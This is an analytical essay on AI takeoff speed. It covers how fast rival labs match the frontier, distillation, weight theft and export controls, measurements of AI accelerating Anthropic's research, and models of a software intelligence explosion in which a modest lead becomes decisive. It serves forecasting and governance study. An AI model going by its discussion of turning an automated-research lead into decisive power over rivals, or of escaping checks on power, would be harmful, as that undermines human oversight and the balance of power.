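Hardware lead times don't prevent a jump that comes from software alone. So many chips are already installed that anyone who found a far better way to train models could apply it to a million of them the same day. A takeoff of weeks would have to come from software, so whether it is possible depends mostly on how much AI can speed up the search for better algorithms with a nearly fixed number of chips.

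## How close behind are the leader's rivals?

If better software suddenly put one lab ahead, its rivals would have only the length of that lead to copy the advance or respond to it. Leads at the frontier lasted about a year in the early 2020s but have lasted weeks or months since 2024.

### How long past leads lasted

| Model | Announced | First rival to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | 14 months |
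| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 12 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro or GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 weeks or 5 months |

Each row involves some judgment about what counts as a match. Jurassic-1 was slightly larger than GPT-3 and did about as well in its developer's tests. But DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020 and kept it private for a year, so GPT-3's real lead was about seven months.

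Whether Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 depends on the version of GPT-4. Epoch AI's October 2025 data give Opus an ECI of 127, against 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The original version scored about 4 points higher than the June one, so Opus roughly matched it.

R1 outscored o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that R1 was still 12 points behind o1 on a broader set of tests, measured on a 100-point scale. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

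Mythos Preview's lead is the hardest to measure because Epoch AI never published an official score for the model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) converted Anthropic's own figures into an ECI of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, too close to tell which model was ahead. By about September, GPT-6 Astra had clearly caught up, with a score of 166. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models in hacking lasted about as long. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in late September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, could also build complete exploits on its own.

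More companies also now have models near the top of the field. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within nine weeks in spring 2026 that scored between 155 and 158 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

Leads have shrunk less in ability than in time because models now improve faster. A 12-month lead was worth about 8 ECI points at the pace before 2024, while a four-month lead is worth about 5 at the current pace. More frequent releases also shorten the measured delays, because a rival that has already trained a comparable model reveals it sooner.

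### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

Most research on how far rivals trail the leader compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and find the first day a public closed model reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

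Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI uses the ECI, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI limited to security skills. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model does.

| Test | Date | Lag |
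|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | 3 months |

The gap between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers tune their models to public questions or fail to keep those questions out of the training data. Closed labs do this too, but *How far behind are open models?* suggests that open-weight developers may do it more. The private figure could also be too high, because OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems and outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

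The measured gap depends just as much on which skills are tested. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 found it less than two months behind on an Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the first index's weight. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models needed to catch up roughly halved with each generation of models. But they still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their tests, which is a reason for caution. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to the day when the lag would reach zero. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on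 a related index. Dborin had doubted this projection from the start, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

All these figures measure past lags. The forward-looking lag, the time followers will take to match today's best model, can only be forecast. scaling01 expected Chinese labs to need about 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, but they may have been quicker. Seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview.

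Unreleased models usually make the measured lag too small. The correction is simple:

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Comparing release dates understates the leader's lead when the leader holds finished models longer than its rivals do. If a closed lab releases a model four months after finishing it, and an open-weight developer releases a comparable one three months later after holding it for one month, the true lag is six months rather than three. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and the public got Fable 5 only in June. Cloutier and colleagues point out that this distortion isn't new, since GPT-4's delay was even longer. It would grow if the leading labs started keeping their best models for internal use.

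### How followers catch up

Followers have managed this with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The essay examines what helps a poorer lab more than a richer one, because an idea that helps both equally leaves the gap in place.

Copying methods helps rivals catch up somewhat. After o1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning, several labs built their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. But richer labs also read published papers, and they hire researchers away from poorer labs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000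 at DeepSeek. A follower that knows exactly what to copy may still need about three months for a new training run.

Distillation favors followers more. The follower sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. This teaches much more per answer than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built by Alibaba:

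| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (math contest) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can be done with about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get the same results with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation alone can't make the follower's model better than the one it copies.

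Nathan Lambert thinks people exaggerate its importance and neglect the market for reinforcement-learning tasks (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026). The richest American labs pay enormous sums for new sets of tasks, and the labs behind them buy the same sets later at a steep discount.

Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which could be copied over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run it. Stolen methods are also useful. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers.

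Rival labs also depend on the same few chip factories, and often on the same cloud companies, so a better chip reaches several of them at about the same time. For one lab to have an exclusive hardware advantage, it would have to buy more chips than its rivals, or a government would have to deny chips to them.

### What could widen the gap

The United States is already restricting Chinese labs' access to chips. Those labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's article that month, "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...".

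"US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until the next release, so if all the followers went from releasing every six months to every twelve, their average lag would rise by about three months. The rule is too new for benchmarks to show any effect.

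Labs can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and by showing less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning from users since its launch, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Keeping the model entirely in-house would be more effective. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use.

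Revenue also favors the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added over $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. That money buys chips, and a large customer base supplies training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning based directly on user feedback as one way closed labs might pull ahead of open-weight models.

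The leader's rivals also have many users. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Epoch AI had cautioned that such rankings are misleading because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. Cheap models also bring in less money per user, so high usage may not help rivals close the gap in compute.

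The leaders' use of AI could become a bigger advantage than any of these. A lab with more chips and a better model can run more AI researchers, so its lead might grow even if the ratio of its chips to its rivals' stayed the same.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models on METR's time horizons. With time horizons doubling every 5.5 months, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress were ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 256.

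Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast. The table gives its lead in months of progress at the old pace, depending on what its rival does:

| Time since the leader sped up | Rival keeps the old pace | Rival speeds up three months later | Rival speeds up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 months | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 6 months | 57 | 30 | 3 |
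| 12 months | 111 | 30 | 3 |

Thirty months of progress at 15.5 points a year is about 39 ECI points, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The rival that speeds up three months later never narrows that gap. But because it makes all the same advances exactly three months after the leader, a chart of lags in months would show nothing unusual.

The lead stays small only if the rival speeds up at once, in which case its lag in calendar time shrinks to about nine days. A rival could speed up at once if the leader sold its best model to everybody, including other labs' researchers, or if the rival stole it. This is much less likely if the leader keeps the model to itself.

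A gradual acceleration produces a smaller lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which software progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. If a rival follows the same curve three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good at the start and about 11 times as good when the leader reaches the tenfold pace. That later lead equals some 16 months of progress at the old pace. The lead reaches thirty months only after the leader has kept up the tenfold pace for three months.

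### Could a modest lead become decisive?

In a September 2026 paper published through GovAI, a research institute, Chan and colleagues argue that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, extends this to modest leads in AI ability generally. Chan and colleagues also argue that checks on power, whether between states or inside companies, work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmaneuver everyone else. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

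The paper gives several reasons it might not happen. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give others time to respond. New technology also needs experiments, materials and factories, which AI may not speed up much. A leader with 16 months of extra software progress might design new weapons but be unable to build them before its rivals had similar designs. This objection applies most to physical weapons and least to hacking.

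Chan and colleagues also suggest that the spread of AI abilities could preserve checks on power, and cite Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models. The lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a period in which leaders sold their best models within months, published some of their methods and lost staff to competitors. A leader that automated its research could stop selling its best models and publishing its methods, and departing employees would know less about discoveries made by AI. Even after copying a method, a rival might still need three months to train a model with it. In that time, a leader working ten times as fast would make as much progress as it used to make in thirty months.

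Some advances favor defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organizations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable open-weight models appeared. The five-month lead was enough to fix some of these vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them, though this depended on Anthropic choosing to share the model. An attacker with the same lead could have exploited the vulnerabilities instead.

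A rival also doesn't need equally good AI to resist. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much more advanced opponent unless that opponent finds a way to disable them. A rival that fears falling permanently behind may also act before it does. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt others to threaten or take preemptive action. This could restrain a leader only if its rivals noticed the acceleration early, while the lead was still a few months of progress.

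## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

A lead of a few months is much more likely to become decisive if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Researchers describe this effect with two numbers. Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The speedup in progress is how many times faster the models improve. Labor uplift is normally larger, because progress also depends on bigger training runs and on the chips researchers need to test their ideas.

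Labs often publish the share of the work that AI does, but that share doesn't convert neatly into either number. If AI instantly did 80% of a researcher's work and the other 20% took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as fast. If checking the AI's output took half of the time saved, the researcher would be only 1.7 times as fast.

### What AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

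Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI can write longer code than a person would, and it makes low-priority jobs easy enough to be worth doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't save four years of research labor.

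Counting merged lines of code can also miss useful work. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. This work probably added almost no merged lines.

Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold figure into labor uplift and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. In a simple model of this type, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times the code means twice the output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa's result assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

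Anthropic also gives every new model the same research exercise. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

The exercise shows that AI is now far better than people at one part of research: improving something that a computer can quickly score. That doesn't mean Claude does research 52 times as fast. Somebody else chose the goal, the program was small enough to test repeatedly, and the starting code evidently had a lot of waste. Experts have already worked on a lab's real training code for years, and a real experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days.

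Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, and the evidence there is weaker. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents investigate whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

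In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results can't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

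When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. However, METR saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Can researchers judge their own speed?

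In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Taken literally, a fourfold labor uplift is enormous. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its technical employees could instead fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

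The best evidence on whether people can estimate how much AI speeds up their work comes from a randomized trial that METR (2025) ran with early-2025 AI tools. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

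A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, though the programmers thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. But nobody knows whether the factor carries over to different people, and today's tools are far better. METR called the trial a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys, because it found that skilled people could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

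METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025, and reported in February 2026 that AI now probably sped programmers up. Programmers who had also been in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the gain, because many participants avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial may have missed the tasks where AI helps most.

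This problem gets worse as AI gets better, and METR notes that trials are also becoming more expensive because people give up more by working without it. As a cheaper alternative, METR examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates suggested that the seven people worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. But people choose to use Claude Code where it helps most, and it isn't clear that a language model can estimate these times accurately. Someone who is 13 times as fast at tasks that used to fill half the week, and no faster at the rest, finishes the week's work only 1.9 times as fast.

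In a larger survey of AI users in 2026, METR therefore asked about value and speed separately. A person might finish a minor tool ten times as fast while adding little that the team values. An Anthropic employee who counted such projects when estimating output could honestly give a high number that has little to do with how fast Claude improves. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce this error.

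METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, objecting to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. A much larger sample would fix only some of these problems, since respondents may all share the same bias.

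### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from measuring how fast a lab's models improve, which doesn't depend on how productive its staff feel. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

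METR's estimate that the pace has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and AI progress had already sped up in 2024, so doubling that pace is a bigger change than doubling the pace of 2022 would have been.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's estimates of how fast its scores have risen since October 2025 depend on the method:

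| Method | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year, whereas 1.1 times the earlier pace is almost no change. METR offers two possible reasons why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its models a better guide to the pace of progress.

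The index alone is also weak evidence that the faster pace will last. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump worth six months of progress and Anthropic otherwise continued at its old pace, the company would have made 18 months of progress in 12. That is 1.5 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's interval. Data from unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely. Mowshowitz reports that these data raised the estimate from about 1.7, in documentation Anthropic published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

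METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. By that guess, if the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that AI could do so soon.

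Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The result also surprised METR's team, which Mowshowitz notes had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Among other possible errors,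 it said the estimate could be too high if the comparison period was unusually slow, or too low if there was more automation than it had realized.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public August risk report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The public report also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

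The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a threshold, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The available measurements are too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2, so such a rule leaves a lot to the lab's own judgment.

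In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush also tried a method that requires no access to a lab. They examined public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Counting finished discoveries avoids the problems with lines of code and staff opinions. But frontier labs keep many of their best algorithms private, so research inside them could speed up without leaving much public trace. The mathematics findings were also soon out of date, because two months later OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Even a clear speedup in mathematics would show that AI can do research, but not that AI research itself was faster.

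### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate that speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

The first step is to separate the two sources of growth in effective compute, which are more training compute and better algorithms (software). Suppose each used to provide half of the growth, or 0.5 units of progress a year out of a total of 1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must provide 1.5 units for the total to reach 2, three times as much as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3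 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step separates researchers from their experiments. An idea for a better algorithm is worth little until somebody tests it, so Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

software progress = labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Its exponents set how much each input matters. With experiment compute unchanged, software progress grows with the square root of labor, so doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore gets a labor uplift of about 4 to 9.

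The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the same two steps to several values, assuming that software used to provide half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration:

| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

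None of the four values of overall progress would surprise METR. If progress doubled but AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the required labor uplift would fall from 9 to 6.8.

Cotra then raises the estimate, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress at twice the old rate makes ideas harder to find more quickly, but Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. The uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, so after several months Cotra thinks it may be about 10. (Whether the uplift can grow fast enough to compound depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

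A tenfold uplift would be more useful than ten times as many employees, since large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. After METR's trial, that agreement is weak evidence. The calculation is also compatible with any uplift from under 3 to over 20, so many different survey answers would have seemed to confirm it.

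The calculation is more useful for checking skeptics' claims. A fourfold labor uplift would double the rate of software progress and, if software provided half of earlier growth, raise overall progress to 1.5 times its earlier rate. In April, Greenblatt considered such an uplift very unlikely. By October, METR's main estimate of overall progress was well above 1.5 times the earlier rate. An uplift of several times is therefore no longer easy to dismiss, although this doesn't show that the staff survey was right in March, because newer models may account for the difference.

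### Did extra chips do part of the work?

Cotra's main calculation keeps compute for experiments at its normal level. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues this is a mistake. When AI lets researchers test many more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to give them more chips, and some of the resulting progress comes from the chips.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labor slightly more weight:

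software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table shows how much labor the formula requires for different speedups. Research compute means compute beyond what the lab would have had on its old growth path.

| Software progress | Research compute unchanged | Research compute doubled | Research compute quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 times the labor | 2 times | 1.1 times |
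| 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 7.4 times | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |

A 2.5-fold speedup thus needs 5.3 times the labor if compute stays the same, but only 3 times if the lab also doubles its researchers' compute, and less than twice if it quadruples their compute. Someone who knew only the speedup couldn't tell which of these cases produced it.

Tadepalli assumes that a lab expands research compute in proportion to labor uplift. If both rise 2.5-fold, labor multiplies progress by 1.66 and compute by 1.51, for a combined 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% still attributed to other factors. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives these figures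 and several of the arguments for them.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. One Anthropic researcher said they were limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. This is expected if coding had become easy and researchers wanted to run many more tests.

The proportional split assumes that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant price. If chips become more expensive as it buys more, it will buy fewer and AI will deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Labor would also deserve more credit if its exponent were much higher than 0.55. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely because companies tend to spend most on whatever contributes most, and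 Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute.

Spending figures are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's research compute grew as much as the argument requires. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2025 was $6.8 billion. These figures imply that spending grew about fourfold a year up to 2025 and just under fivefold a year since then. Anthropic would therefore have perhaps 1.2 times as much compute as if growth had continued at the earlier rate, and by the formula, the extra compute would speed up software progress by less than 10%.

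Research could also have taken a larger share of the total, but even if Anthropic had moved all its customers' chips to research in 2025, research compute would have grown only 1.7-fold. The company instead served far more customers in 2026. A 2.5-fold rise above the old path therefore looks unachievable, and AI's share is probably closer to METR's 80% than to Tadepalli's 44%. However, the spending estimates may not all cover the same things, and the number of chips a dollar bought varied.

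Better data could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it gives a first snapshot of the company's own figures. Regular snapshots could show whether research compute has been growing faster than before, which a single one can't.

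Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra chips, on the grounds that the chips became worth buying only once AI could help use them. That would be a reasonable way to explain why Anthropic sped up over a year, but misleading for a takeoff lasting weeks, when a lab can't get many more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor and ten times the research compute make software progress ten times as fast, but ten times the labor alone makes it only 3.5 times as fast.

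## Would automated research keep accelerating or hit limits?

A takeoff lasting weeks requires each improvement from AI labor to make the next one come sooner, on nearly the same chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion because better algorithms alone drive it.

### The basic model

In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the answer depends largely on one number, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort ever put into the software doubles. Software that is twice as good needs half as much computing for the same result.

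Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easier ideas are gone, and cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each further doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, done by a workforce twice as large:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

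If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, it slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months | 4 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months | 1 month |
| 1 | equally long | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years | 3.6 years |

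Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. At the recent pace of roughly threefold improvement a year, that would take a little over six years, or about seven and a half months per doubling. The table also assumes that automation has already made software progress 2.5 times as fast as that.

Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode is correct in this model, since steady progress requires r to be exactly 1. But either can happen slowly. Ten doublings take 23 months at r = 1.1 and 43 months at r = 0.9, so people might have trouble telling which case they were in during the first two years.

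### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r from two growth rates. If algorithms and research inputs have both grown steadily, then:

r = ln(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research inputs)

They use threefold growth for both, which puts r at exactly 1. Their paper also lists other published estimates of algorithmic progress, and these give very different answers:

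| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs triple each year | r if inputs double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
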